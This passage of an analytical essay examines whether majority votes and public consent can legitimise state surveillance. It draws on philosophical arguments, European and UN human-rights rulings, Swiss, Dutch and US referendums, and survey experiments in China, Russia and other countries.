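This theory explains why the losers of a vote are bound by it much better than Locke's highway example does, but it also sets a stricter standard for governments. It gives no authority to a government that has never held a fair vote, even if 80% of the people approve of what that government does. Surveillance can also damage the process that authorised it. If opponents of the cameras expect the police to record who comes to their meetings, some will stay at home, and the next vote will be less equal than the last.

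### A measure that passes 60 to 40 and does more harm than good

Equal votes count people, whatever each of them has at stake. Suppose that 100 residents vote on a camera network, and that each votes according to how it would affect them:

| Group | People | Effect on each | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel safer | 60 | +1 | +60 | Yes |
| Dislike being watched | 35 | −0.5 | −17.5 | No |
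| Face repeated stops and questioning | 5 | −10 | −50 | No |
| Everyone | 100 | | −7.5 | Passes 60 to 40 |

The measure wins comfortably but leaves the town worse off, because the winners gain 60 units and the losers lose 67.5. The winners could not fully compensate the losers out of their gains.

The town's net loss depends on the assumption that the five people lose ten units each. If they lost 8 each, the cameras would produce a net gain of 2.5, and the break-even point is 8.5. The example therefore supports two separate complaints. The first is that the town as a whole loses, which better software or politer policing might put right. The second is that five people bear most of the burden of everybody else's safety, which would remain true at 8 units, even though the town as a whole would gain.

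Defenders of majority rule can point out that nobody has a reliable way to measure such units, and that an official who claimed to have one could use it to overrule any vote. They can also say that minorities bargain. The measure fails if eleven of the sixty change sides, and each of them gains only 1 unit from it, so the losers could offer them something worth more. Legislators do this when they trade support on one bill for support on another, though it helps only groups that have something to trade.

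The pattern over many votes matters more than any single result. Imagine twenty such measures. If the groups are drawn at random each time, everyone can expect to be among the unlucky five once and to lose 1.5 units in total. That is a bad outcome, but everyone shares it equally. If the groups never change, sixty people gain 20 units each and five lose 200 each. Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that persistent minorities like these five weaken a democracy's authority. His defence of equal votes fits best where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops overall, and here the five have far more at stake than the others.

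### Who ends up among the five

Voters usually have some idea whether the police will stop them. *Public support for state surveillance* (Ziller and Helbling, 2021) reports a survey experiment in four European democracies that found more support for surveillance when it targeted potential criminals. People may reasonably prefer a measure that leaves most of the innocent alone. They may also assume that "potential criminals" means other people, although the phrase includes people who have not committed a crime and the authorities decide whom it covers.

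In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities have defined the category extremely broadly. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the region's system for combining data on residents. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), found that the system directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using unusual amounts of electricity, avoiding the front door or rarely socialising with neighbours. The system mainly affected Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detention of members of these groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects that conclusion and describes its policy as counter-terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including one on a market in Ürümqi in 2014 that killed dozens of people,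 but these attacks do not explain why police should investigate someone for avoiding the front door.

Nobody in Xinjiang voted on the surveillance there, and a national vote would not have protected the Uyghurs it targeted, because they make up less than 1% of China's population. In Xinjiang itself they are about 45%. Whoever decides which population votes may therefore decide the result. A majority vote cannot settle which population that should be, because someone would first have to choose who votes on it.

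### Whether rights limit what a majority may grant

Königs notes that most theorists of democracy think some policies remain illegitimate even after a proper vote. On one view, violating a right counts against a decision, but the decision keeps some authority because it was made democratically. Christiano thinks that a clear violation of core rights removes that authority altogether. He imagines a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If democratic decisions always carried weight, such a small wrong to one person could hardly outweigh the will of everybody else, yet the decision plainly has no authority. By the same reasoning, a 99% majority could not authorise the police to read one harmless journalist's messages out of spite.

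Christiano lists privacy among the rights that public equality requires, but also says that the principle, if extended too far, becomes as controversial as the disputes it should settle. It probably protects people from having all their private letters read but not from a camera at a junction, and many real proposals lie somewhere between the two.

The laws that the surveillance enforces also matter. Königs thinks laws against terrorism and serious crime are unlikely to violate basic liberties. Taiwan's "digital fence" during the Covid pandemic is a harder case. It used phone locations to alert the authorities when people left their place of quarantine. Königs leaves open whether that was justified.

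International law also sets a limit. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, family, home or correspondence. A majority could largely avoid the ban on "unlawful" interference by changing the law. The ban on "arbitrary" interference is harder to avoid, because the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1988 that interference can be arbitrary even when a law provides for it, and that it must be reasonable in the circumstances. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the Committee applied this to Tasmania's ban on sex between men, which the state's elected parliament had kept in force. But the Committee cannot compel anyone to comply, governments may suspend Article 17 in a public emergency, and China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

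The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments, and has had to decide how much surveillance the European Convention on Human Rights permits. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which the intelligence agencies collect communications in huge quantities and then search them. The Court did not prohibit the practice. It left governments wide discretion over whether they need such a system, but required safeguards at every stage, and found three faults in the British one:

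- A minister approved the warrants, instead of someone independent of the government.
- Applications for warrants did not have to describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal approval for search terms tied to a particular person, such as an email address.

Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro several days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. The Russian government did not admit to using facial recognition, but in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights could see no other explanation for how quickly the police had identified him. The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free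 expression, and that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society.

The two judgments restrict how governments watch people, and for what purpose, more than how many people they watch. Under *Big Brother Watch*, a majority that wanted routine monitoring could have quite a lot of it, provided that it set up independent supervision. Under *Glukhin v. Russia*, it could not use that monitoring to track down a peaceful protester for carrying a cardboard figure.

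### Whether judges should set the limit

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects to giving courts the last word over elected legislatures. People who take rights seriously still disagree about what those rights are, and Waldron sees no reason to think that judges protect them better than legislators do, since precedent and the wording of texts distract courts. In the 1960s the British Parliament debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously, and reached liberal results without judges forcing it to. Judges also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, as in *Big Brother Watch*, where they divided twelve to five over intelligence received from foreign agencies. If a majority must decide, Waldron prefers one that ordinary citizens elected. The objection is strongest when voters themselves approved the law, as Swiss voters had before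 a court found fault with their country's surveillance rules.

Part of Waldron's argument does not apply to the Strasbourg cases. He objects to courts that can refuse to apply a statute, but accepts that courts may hold officials to the law. *Glukhin* largely concerned police conduct. *Big Brother Watch* did concern a statute, but the Court could not strike it down, and Parliament had already replaced it in 2016. An assembly of national parliamentarians also chooses the Court's judges, so they are not wholly unelected.

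In *Democracy and Judicial Review*, Annabelle Lever defends judicial review without claiming that courts make better decisions. She says it lets individuals assert their rights against the government much as they assert them against each other. The five people in the example will never win the vote, but any one of them can bring a case. Other defenders argue that a court's two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If it wrongly blocks a camera network, the sixty lose 1 unit each, and if it wrongly allows one, the five lose 10 each.

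Christiano treats whether courts should have the power to strike down laws as a mostly empirical question. They should have it if they reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave the rest alone, and Christiano is not sure that American courts do. Something is lost even when a court decides correctly, because it would have been better for the legislature to decide properly.

Waldron's argument also depends on working democratic institutions and citizens who mostly care about rights, and Waldron accepts that some countries may need courts to protect people against prejudice over race, sex or religion. Places where a majority uses surveillance against a minority it dislikes are likely to fail at least one of these conditions. They may also lack courts that the government obeys. By the time Glukhin won his case, Russia had left the European Convention and passed a law against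 carrying out the Court's new judgments.

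## What happened when voters decided on surveillance

A referendum comes closer to a free collective choice than a survey does, because people vote in secret on a particular proposal, usually after a public campaign against it, and the government can lose. Five such votes went different ways:

| Vote | Who brought it about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, September 2016 | Opponents, by petition | 65.5% for new intelligence powers |
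| Netherlands, March 2018 | Opponents, by petition | 49.44% against new intelligence powers, 46.53% for |
| San Francisco, March 2024 | The mayor | 54.09% for wider police powers, including cameras and drones |
| League City, Texas, November 2026 | The mayor and council | 54% against keeping number-plate readers |
| York, Maine, November 2026 | Residents, by petition | A majority for banning number-plate readers |

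### Switzerland: the voters said yes, and a court found fault

In September 2015 the Swiss parliament passed the Intelligence Service Act, which let the Federal Intelligence Service tap phones, search emails and hide cameras and microphones in private places. It also allowed cable monitoring, in which the service copies traffic from the cables that carry communications across the border and searches it for chosen terms. Socialist and Green politicians collected the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum, and the ballot asked voters whether they accepted the Act.

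Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, summarised both sides in *Federal Act on the Intelligence Service*. Opponents said the Act permitted blanket surveillance of ordinary citizens. The government denied this and promised strict authorisation procedures, stronger supervision of the service and a right to appeal. It estimated that the service would use the new powers about a dozen times a year, according to DW's *Swiss vote for more government surveillance* (2016). Defence minister Guy Parmelin said Switzerland was "leaving the basement and coming up to the ground floor" by international standards.

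Turnout was about 43%, so the 65.5% who voted yes were about 28% of eligible voters. It would be hard to call them naive, since many remembered the scandal of 1989, when the public learned that the intelligence services had kept files on 900,000 people in a country of fewer than seven million.

The Act took effect on 1 September 2017. Digitale Gesellschaft, a digital-rights association, and several individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the service to stop its radio and cable monitoring. The service refused that month, saying it had to apply the law. In December 2020 the Federal Supreme Court described the monitoring as mass surveillance and told a lower court to examine whether it was lawful. The lower court issued its judgment, A-6444/2020, on 19 November 2025.

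In the Federal Administrative Court's *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), the judges explain that the monitoring, in its current form, breaches both the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. They tested it against the safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights had required in *Big Brother Watch*. Their findings match up closely with the government's promises in 2016:

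| The government's promise in 2016 | The court's finding in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Strict authorisation procedures | An independent court does approve the monitoring in advance |
| Stronger supervision | Supervision of how the service gathers information is not effective enough |
| A right to appeal | People have no sufficiently effective way to get the monitoring reviewed afterwards |

The judges also found that the law did not ensure that the service processed only relevant and accurate data, and did not protect journalists' sources or conversations between lawyers and clients.

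The government had not hidden cable monitoring from voters. Seven weeks before the vote, the intelligence service (NDB) had published a fact sheet about it, *Botschaft NDG* (2016), and opponents had talked about little else. The estimate of a dozen uses a year was less helpful because it counted operations, and a single cable operation can take in many people's messages. Switzerland's intelligence oversight body, AB-ND, describes cable monitoring in *Datenablage und -triage in der Kabelaufklärung* (2025) as one of the country's most efficient technical sources. But it adds that the method requires storing large amounts of data, some of which the service may have no right to keep.

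Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) told the court that the service's practice matched neither the law nor what politicians had said before passing it. But the court held that people could foresee well enough when the service might monitor them. On that finding, voters knew roughly what power they were granting. They were wrong, however, about the safeguards, which were a large part of the government's case for granting it.

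The court said that the monitoring should stop. But because Parliament was already revising the Act and the monitoring matters for security, the judges allowed five years to correct the faults. If Parliament has not corrected them by late 2030, when the Act will have been in force for 13 years, the monitoring must end unless the Federal Supreme Court decides otherwise on appeal. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026) argues that no revision could make this kind of monitoring lawful.

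In autumn 2026 the plan to widen the service's powers was further along than the plan to correct the faults. The government had split the revision into parts and was handling the court's demands separately, according to save.ch's *Revision of the Intelligence Service Act*, which reprints an official release. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025) reported that the government had promised a bill on those demands for autumn 2026.

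The main bill had meanwhile reached both chambers. The lower house wanted to go further than the government proposed and let the service use AI for profiling, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will dem Nachrichtendienst KI-Profiling erlauben* (2022, since updated). A minority of six members had moved to send the bill back and delete cable monitoring. On 16 September the upper house also backed wider powers in principle, as Diemer (2026) reported in *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*.

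The 2016 vote did not cover AI profiling. Voters may get a say on it now, because the Greens want a referendum on the revision (Bodoky, 2026, *NDG revision clears next hurdle, Greens want referendum*). Defenders of the Swiss system can fairly cite this as evidence that it works, because voters chose, a court found faults, and voters can choose again. But the process has been slow, and the monitoring has continued throughout.

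An outside body also had some influence, since Swiss judges were applying standards from Strasbourg to a law that Swiss voters had approved. But Switzerland had joined the Convention voluntarily. In November 2018, two years after the surveillance vote, about 66% of voters also rejected a proposal to put the constitution above international treaties, which supporters had presented as a defence against "foreign judges".

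### The Netherlands: an advisory no

Dutch voters narrowly rejected a similar proposal eighteen months after the Swiss vote. The Intelligence and Security Services Act extended bulk interception from radio and satellite links to cables. Supporters said the services needed this because most communication now travels by cable. Critics called it the *sleepwet*, or trawl-net law, because it would catch the data of people who weren't suspected of anything. They also objected that the services could pass intercepted data to foreign partners without first examining it. A group of Amsterdam students started the petition that led to the referendum.

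According to the Electoral Council, 3,317,496 people voted against the Act and 3,122,628 voted for it, on a turnout of 51.54%. Another 4.03% of valid ballots were blank, so neither side reached half. Among those who picked a side, 51.5% voted against. About 25% of all eligible voters voted against the Act and about 24% voted for it.

DutchNews.nl's *Referendum 'no' vote is major headache for Dutch coalition government* reported that the result surprised ministers, because every poll had predicted a clear yes. The campaign may have changed people's minds, or opponents may have been more likely to turn out. Either way, a government that had relied on the polls would have claimed public support for a law that voters were about to reject. Ton Siedsma, of the privacy group Bits of Freedom, thought the referendum had at least produced a proper debate about privacy and security.

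The vote was only advisory. It obliged the government to reconsider the Act, but not to withdraw it, and Sybrand Buma, who led one of the coalition parties, had suggested ignoring the result. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that the government would look at the legislation again. In April 2018 it announced some changes:

- The services would have to make interception "as targeted as possible".
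- They could still keep intercepted data for up to three years, but would need fresh permission every year.
- They would have to assess their foreign partners sooner than planned.

Some of these changes were improvements, but the government chose them, and the Act took effect on 1 May 2018 with bulk cable interception intact. Ministers could not tell from a single question about a long and complicated law which parts voters objected to. *De Telegraaf*, a conservative newspaper, had said that the services needed to be well equipped but that the law was far too broadly worded, so some people who voted no probably wanted a narrower law rather than the old one.

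The government also abolished the advisory referendum. The coalition had agreed to do this before the surveillance vote, after a 2016 referendum went against an EU agreement with Ukraine. The Senate approved the repeal in July 2018, and the law prevented opponents from demanding a referendum on it. When a temporary law in 2024 gave the intelligence services more freedom to investigate countries with offensive cyber programmes, Dutch voters could not force a national vote on it.

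### San Francisco: one question about many things

In 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition and made the police get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, before using new surveillance technology. Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on the ballot five years later, largely reversed the second rule. It let police use a new technology for a year without the Board's approval, according to KQED's *Proposition E*.

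The measure passed by 120,529 votes to 102,288, according to the certified result in Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*, and police were flying drones by the summer. Breed had argued that officers needed modern tools against retail theft and car break-ins, and should spend less time on paperwork. The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California had said the measure would allow secret surveillance without safety policies or public input. Four members of the Police Commission, which sets police policy, had complained that Breed drafted it without consulting officers or the public.

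It is unclear how many voters wanted the surveillance, because the same question also covered reports on the use of force, car chases, record-keeping and the powers of the Police Commission. A voter who cared about car chases had to accept the cameras as well. The measure won by 18,241 votes. The surveillance would have lost on its own if the yes voters who disliked it outnumbered the no voters who liked it by about 9,100, or about one yes voter in thirteen. It could also have won by more, since some people who voted no may have wanted the cameras and objected only to the car chases.

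The ballot question didn't mention facial recognition either. According to Ballotpedia, a yes vote also allowed the use of cameras with facial recognition without approval from the Board or the Commission. The Civil Liberties Union, citing the City Attorney, warned about drones that scan faces.

### League City and York: voting on cameras already in use

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and record its plate, appearance, location and time. Police can search the records or get an alert when a vehicle on a watch list passes. League City, a Houston suburb of 120,000 people, had 55 of these cameras. In November 2026 it asked residents whether the police should keep using them.

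League City, Texas's vote on its Flock license plate cameras was officially nonbinding, but the council had unanimously agreed to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of the certified result if residents voted no. Residents voted no by 25,436 to 21,673, according to unofficial figures in Percival (2026), *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*. Those figures did not yet include all the votes from one of the city's two counties. The city was preparing to end the programme the next day, according to Spurs (2026), *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

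The mayor, Nick Long, had told the council that the cameras "definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns". He mentioned a missing 15-year-old they had helped to find. But several Texas police departments had arrested officers or opened investigations over alleged misuse of Flock data. The ballot question referred only to the city's own police and did not mention that more than 400 agencies could access League City's records. The city did publish that number online, along with how often its officers searched the records (about 200 times a month).

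These voters show that people familiar with surveillance do not always approve of it. They had lived with the cameras and could look up how the police used them, so they knew more about what they were deciding than the Swiss did in 2016.

York, a coastal town in Maine, had only four cameras. Police said the cameras helped with investigations and missing people, while residents worried about where the data went, according to The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*. Voters approved a measure that removes the cameras and requires a public vote before the town installs any new surveillance technology. The vote requirement may matter more than the removal, because it makes the town ask residents before it buys something rather than after.

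Lipton (2026) wrote in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* that voters had "overwhelmingly" decided against number-plate readers. Lipton works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants to get rid of the readers. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong for League City, where 46% of voters wanted to keep the cameras.

Results from two towns are also weak evidence of American opinion, because votes like these happen mainly where people are already arguing about the cameras and officials are willing to hold a vote or a petition forces them to. In August 2026 the council of Conroe, also near Houston, voted 3–2 against letting residents decide, according to ABC13 Houston's *Conroe City Council rejects proposal to let citizens decide* (2026). Other councils have cancelled their contracts without a referendum, as South Portland, Maine, did in June.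 No other American city voted on Flock cameras that November, but Runnels (2026), in *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras*, reports that Kyle and Laredo in Texas plan to do so in May 2027.

### Whether fear decided the result

Lisa Mazzone, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, said that supporters had won with "a campaign of fear". This is plausible, because the Swiss voted ten months after the attacks that killed 130 people in Paris and two months after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice. Parliament had passed the law seven weeks before the Paris attacks, so they can't explain why it was written, but they may well have helped it win the referendum.

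But the Dutch voted no after a year in which terrorists attacked Manchester, London and Barcelona. Two referendums in different countries aren't enough to isolate the effect of an attack, and nobody knows how the Swiss would have voted in a year with fewer attacks.

San Francisco shows that people can worry about crime even when it is falling. Public safety dominated the city's mayoral race in early 2024. Yet in *Mayor London N. Breed on the Passage of Prop E* (San Francisco Mayor's Office, 2024), Breed reported that crime in 2023 was the lowest in ten years, except for 2020, and that property crime in February 2024 was 29% lower than a year before. Voters may still have thought there was too much crime, which would be a good reason to vote for Prop E, and a better one than believing that crime was rising.

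A choice influenced by an attack can still be free. The attack is evidence of a real risk, and ignoring it would not make the choice any better. But the fear may last only a few months, while the powers may last for decades. A second vote some years later would show whether people still wanted the powers. Of these five places, only Switzerland seems likely to hold one soon.

### From limited powers to monitoring everyone

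Most of what these voters considered falls well short of surveillance-heavy governance. The Swiss phone taps needed a warrant. Swiss and Dutch cable interception collected data in bulk, but an independent body had to approve it first, and the Swiss service could not process messages between two people in Switzerland. San Francisco's voters approved cameras and drones without being told how many or where they would go.

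League City came closest to a vote on mass surveillance, because the license plate readers its voters rejected logged every car that passed. But the city had only about one reader for every 2,200 residents, whereas China has 600 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two or three people. The comparison is loose, since the Chinese figure includes cameras of all kinds, but it gives some idea of how far these votes are from a decision to monitor everyone.

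Swiss voters had heard that the service would use its powers about a dozen times a year, under strict conditions, and some of them presumably voted yes for that reason, so the 65.5% shouldn't be counted as support for mass monitoring. The Dutch result doesn't show that people would refuse every form of bulk interception either, since many might have accepted the same power with a shorter retention period or a ban on sharing unexamined data.

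The places that held these votes also had opposition parties, a free press and courts that could rule against the government. Opponents could collect signatures under their own names without expecting trouble from the police. If the authorities in Xinjiang held a referendum, residents would have to campaign against the monitoring while the police read their messages and recorded whom they met.

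## Whether people know what they are accepting

Consent covers only what the person giving it understands. A resident who accepts street cameras because they help to catch car thieves has not agreed to let the police use them to find out who went to a protest meeting. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out that this holds even when the first use leads to the second, because people can agree to something without seeing what follows from it.

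A government that cites public support for surveillance has to show that people know roughly what they are supporting, though it is harder to say how much they have to know.

### How much knowledge consent needs

Full understanding is too much to ask of people who accept surveillance. *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), from the German research institute MERICS, describes China's social credit as many separate measures and pilot projects, with several hundred policy documents behind them. Nobody could study it as a single system. Voters in democracies don't know much either. Verasight's *Most Americans don't know what their state spends on facial recognition* (2025) reports that 52% of 1,000 Americans were not familiar with their state's facial recognition spending. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 that voters have little reason to study the issues because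 one vote almost never decides an election. If such ordinary ignorance invalidated consent, hardly any policy would have the public's consent.

Voters can often manage without the details of a proposal if they know who supports and who opposes it, though not where only one side dares to speak. In 1988, Californians voted on five rival, very technical insurance proposals. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters leaving the polls in Los Angeles County. Those who knew few details but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like those who knew the details well. San Francisco's voters could take the same shortcut in 2024, because the mayor and the American Civil Liberties Union had both taken public positions on Proposition E.

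Medical law has a more usable standard than full understanding. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, had a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk, expecting that Montgomery would ask for a caesarean if she knew. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. By that standard, residents asked to accept surveillance needn't know how software matches faces, but they do need to know anything likely to change their answer.

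It also matters why somebody doesn't know. League City published how often its police searched the number-plate records, so a resident who never looked has little to complain about. Someone equally uninformed because their government hid the figures has a much better complaint.

Facts about how the authorities will use the technology are the most likely to change many people's answer. According to RAND's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024), the 2,800 American adults surveyed in 2021 cared more about what the government did with a technology than about which technology it used, and were most suspicious of uses such as watching protests. In RAND's *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, 88% called it important that the government explain how it will use facial recognition, but only 60% said the same about being able to opt out.

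### What Chinese state media leave out

Chinese citizens get plenty of information about social credit, but nearly all of it is favourable or neutral. Xu, Kostka and Cao, in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), attribute part of the system's popularity to this coverage. They read 646 news scripts and articles about it from the country's three most important state outlets. About 18 of these (2.8%) were negative, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Only one mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence, although at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes.

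Even a citizen who followed the news closely would have missed a fact that many people would think important, so this is more than the indifference Downs described.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 Chinese internet users and found more support for social credit among those who had learned about it from state media. The coverage may persuade people, or people who already like the government may choose its news. Still, official arguments seem to reach the public. Steinhardt and Göbel (2026), in *Protecting society from itself*, examined over 1,500 social media items about social credit and concluded that the state had some success in presenting it as protection against a society without norms.

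### What happens when researchers supply the missing facts

An experiment can separate the effect of learning about surveillance from the traits of people who seek out that information. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group about a use of surveillance they may not have known about, then compare their answers with those of people who weren't told. If the answers are the same, either people already knew or they didn't mind.

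In 2019 Xu and colleagues ran an experiment on support for social credit with 750 students at three leading Chinese universities. One group read how social credit helps to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. A second read how it can punish a citizen who criticises the government, a third read about both, and a control group read neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the punishment of critics cut support by 12%, which would bring it to about 6.6. Support fell more among students who relied only on state media.

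Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support, perhaps because the students had heard many such stories. Praise may work better elsewhere. IDOS (2026), a German development research institute, ran an experiment on how Turkey's government promotes its online petition service, and concluded that useful digital services combined with skilful propaganda can entrench an autocratic government.

Whereas the Chinese students read about somebody else's punishment, Guo and Kostka tried to make the danger feel closer in *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025). In the summer of 2023, they showed each of 4,507 people in China one of nine versions of a story about Xiao Zhang, a fictional character with an ordinary life. In some versions, Xiao Zhang finds out that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and private chats. In others, a friend explains that cameras capture everyone's face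 and movements as soon as they leave home. The versions with censorship differed in whether it affected Xiao Zhang's own posts or websites in general. One version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship.

Respondents said how far they understood, accepted, were satisfied with and supported what the authorities were doing. They answered once as if they were Xiao Zhang, and once about government policy in their own lives. The table gives the average change compared with stories that left the item out:

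| What the story included | Attitude as Xiao Zhang | Attitude in real life |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Xiao Zhang personally | −0.53 | −0.24 |
| Surveillance of everyone in public | −0.25 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| Censorship of Xiao Zhang's own posts | −0.35 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Censorship of websites in general | −0.18 (could be chance) | 0.00 |

These effects are small. If the researchers added up the four answers, each scored from 1 to 5, the scale runs from 4 to 20, and the largest effect is about 3% of that range.

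Personal surveillance had about twice the effect of general surveillance. The story changed opinions about Xiao Zhang's life much more than opinions about real life. Guo and Kostka suggest that respondents were either concealing their views of real policy or rationalizing the monitoring. Respondents may instead have accepted the story but not thought it described them.

The comparison between personal and general surveillance is flawed because the personal version had the authorities reading chats and payment records, while the general one had cameras in streets and stations. People may have objected more to having their chats read than to being the target. The researchers' 50 interviews, with 64 people in ten cities, fit either explanation. Several interviewees barely noticed cameras, and one said that "only criminals will mind", but another felt disgust at the monitoring of private conversations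 on the messaging app WeChat.

### Cameras are popular, but monitoring phones is not

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, compared kinds of monitoring directly. They questioned 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them under 40, in two separate samples. All of them first read about benefits, such as catching criminals and tracing infections. Some then also read that the state collects and analyses citizens' daily activities, some that it uses the same tools against people it sees as a threat, and some read both. Support ran from 1 to 4, where 2 means "oppose" and 3 means "support":

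| Kind of monitoring | Average support | Fall after reading both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential compounds | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone locations | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing chats, searches and purchases on phones | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

The kind of monitoring affected support far more than the information did. Support was more than a point lower for analysing phone use than for street cameras, whereas reading both facts never lowered it by more than about 0.3. Respondents on average opposed analysing phone use, and the effect sizes imply that this was true even of those who had read only about the benefits.

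An ordinary description of a system can therefore include the fact that decides whether people accept it. Knowing that the state would read their messages was enough for these respondents to object, even without being told about repression. A survey that asks whether people support "digital surveillance" in general leaves that fact out, and one that asks only about cameras will get a much more favourable answer.

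### How an average can hide a lost majority

A clear majority of the Chinese students probably still supported social credit after the 12% drop in average support, since the new average of 6.6 out of 10 is well above the middle. But the average doesn't show how many students changed sides. It could have fallen by 0.9 points because every student became slightly less enthusiastic, or because 15 in 100 dropped six points each, from strong support to strong opposition, while the rest didn't move. This difference matters for consent, because in the second case 15 in 100 had been supporting something they would have rejected if they had known more about it.

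Figures from Russia show how much this can matter. Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, ran a telephone experiment with 2,462 Russians in October 2022. They described a state platform that would make dealing with officials easier, and would also combine citizens' data with sources such as camera footage to prosecute people who "violate law and order". Only the examples of what that meant varied, and in each example the penalty was a ban from public transport:

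| Example of breaking the law | Russians who approved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Breaking a bench in a playground | 67.3% |
| Taking part in an unauthorised protest | 45.9% |
| Both | 59.6% |

The protest example lowered approval by 24 percentage points and turned a large majority into a minority. Yet on the four-step scale that respondents used, the average fell by only 8.8%, which is less than the 12% in China. The two figures are compatible because going from "would rather approve" to "would rather not approve" is a single step. If 24 people in 100 take it, the average falls by 0.24, or about 9% of an average of 2.7. (Respondents could also say that they didn't know, so 45.9% approval does not mean that all the others were against.)

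The example with both the bench and the protest is probably the fairest, since a real system would do both kinds of thing. With that description, a majority of Russians still approved, although about one in ten respondents would have changed sides because of it.

Karpa and Rochlitz repeated the experiment online with 1,000 people in each of four other countries. Without an example, 74.8% approved in Estonia, 66.7% in Turkey, 65.9% in Germany and 45.9% in the United States. The protest example significantly lowered approval in Estonia, Turkey and Germany. In the United States the fall could have been due to chance, partly because Americans aged 60 and over liked the platform more when they heard it would identify protesters. Knowing how a government will use surveillance does not always put people off, and some people want it for the purpose critics warn about.

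### Whether support rests on ignorance

One reading of these experiments is that people support surveillance because they don't know what it is for. Support fell nearly everywhere when researchers told people that surveillance was used against critics, and in China support fell most among students who had heard only the official version. The people who changed their minds had not consented to the system as it really works, even if they had earlier told a pollster they supported it.

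The other reading is that most of the support remains. This fits Chinese street cameras particularly well, since a 4% drop from 3.35 leaves about 3.2, still on the favourable side of "support". Kostka's 2019 survey also found that approval of social credit was highest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who should be the hardest to keep uninformed.

The evidence about education has since become less clear. Chen and Zhan found that university graduates were less willing to accept phone tracking, and Karpa and Rochlitz found more scepticism among educated people in Russia, Estonia, Germany and the United States. Guo and Kostka report the strongest reactions among people in their late twenties to mid-thirties, better-educated people and those who follow foreign news. If the information worked mainly by surprising people, these groups should have reacted least, since they probably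 knew more of it already. Perhaps they were readier to believe it, or it reminded them of doubts they already had.

Some people may show no reaction because the researchers told them nothing new. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that many of the people interviewed for Kostka's research assumed the security services could already get any such data, so they worried less about social credit providing it. Their approval of social credit is therefore little evidence of whether they accept the security services' access. They saw that access as a fact they could not change and judged only what social credit would add.

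Other people may never have weighed the details. Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, found that people's views of AI's benefits to society predicted their support for military AI better than any of their views about its military use, and describes a similar pattern for AI in policing. In all five countries that Karpa and Rochlitz studied, people who liked the direction their country was taking also tended to favour the platform. People who were satisfied with public services also tended to favour it in Estonia, Germany, the United States and Turkey. This is evidence against the idea that people want such systems to make up for institutions that don't work, although Kostka's findings support that idea for China.

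Relying on trust in this way can be reasonable. Voters do it with most laws, and a resident who has found the police honest for twenty years has some evidence about how they will use cameras. But trust becomes a poor substitute for knowledge when the government also controls the news that would show whether it deserves that trust.

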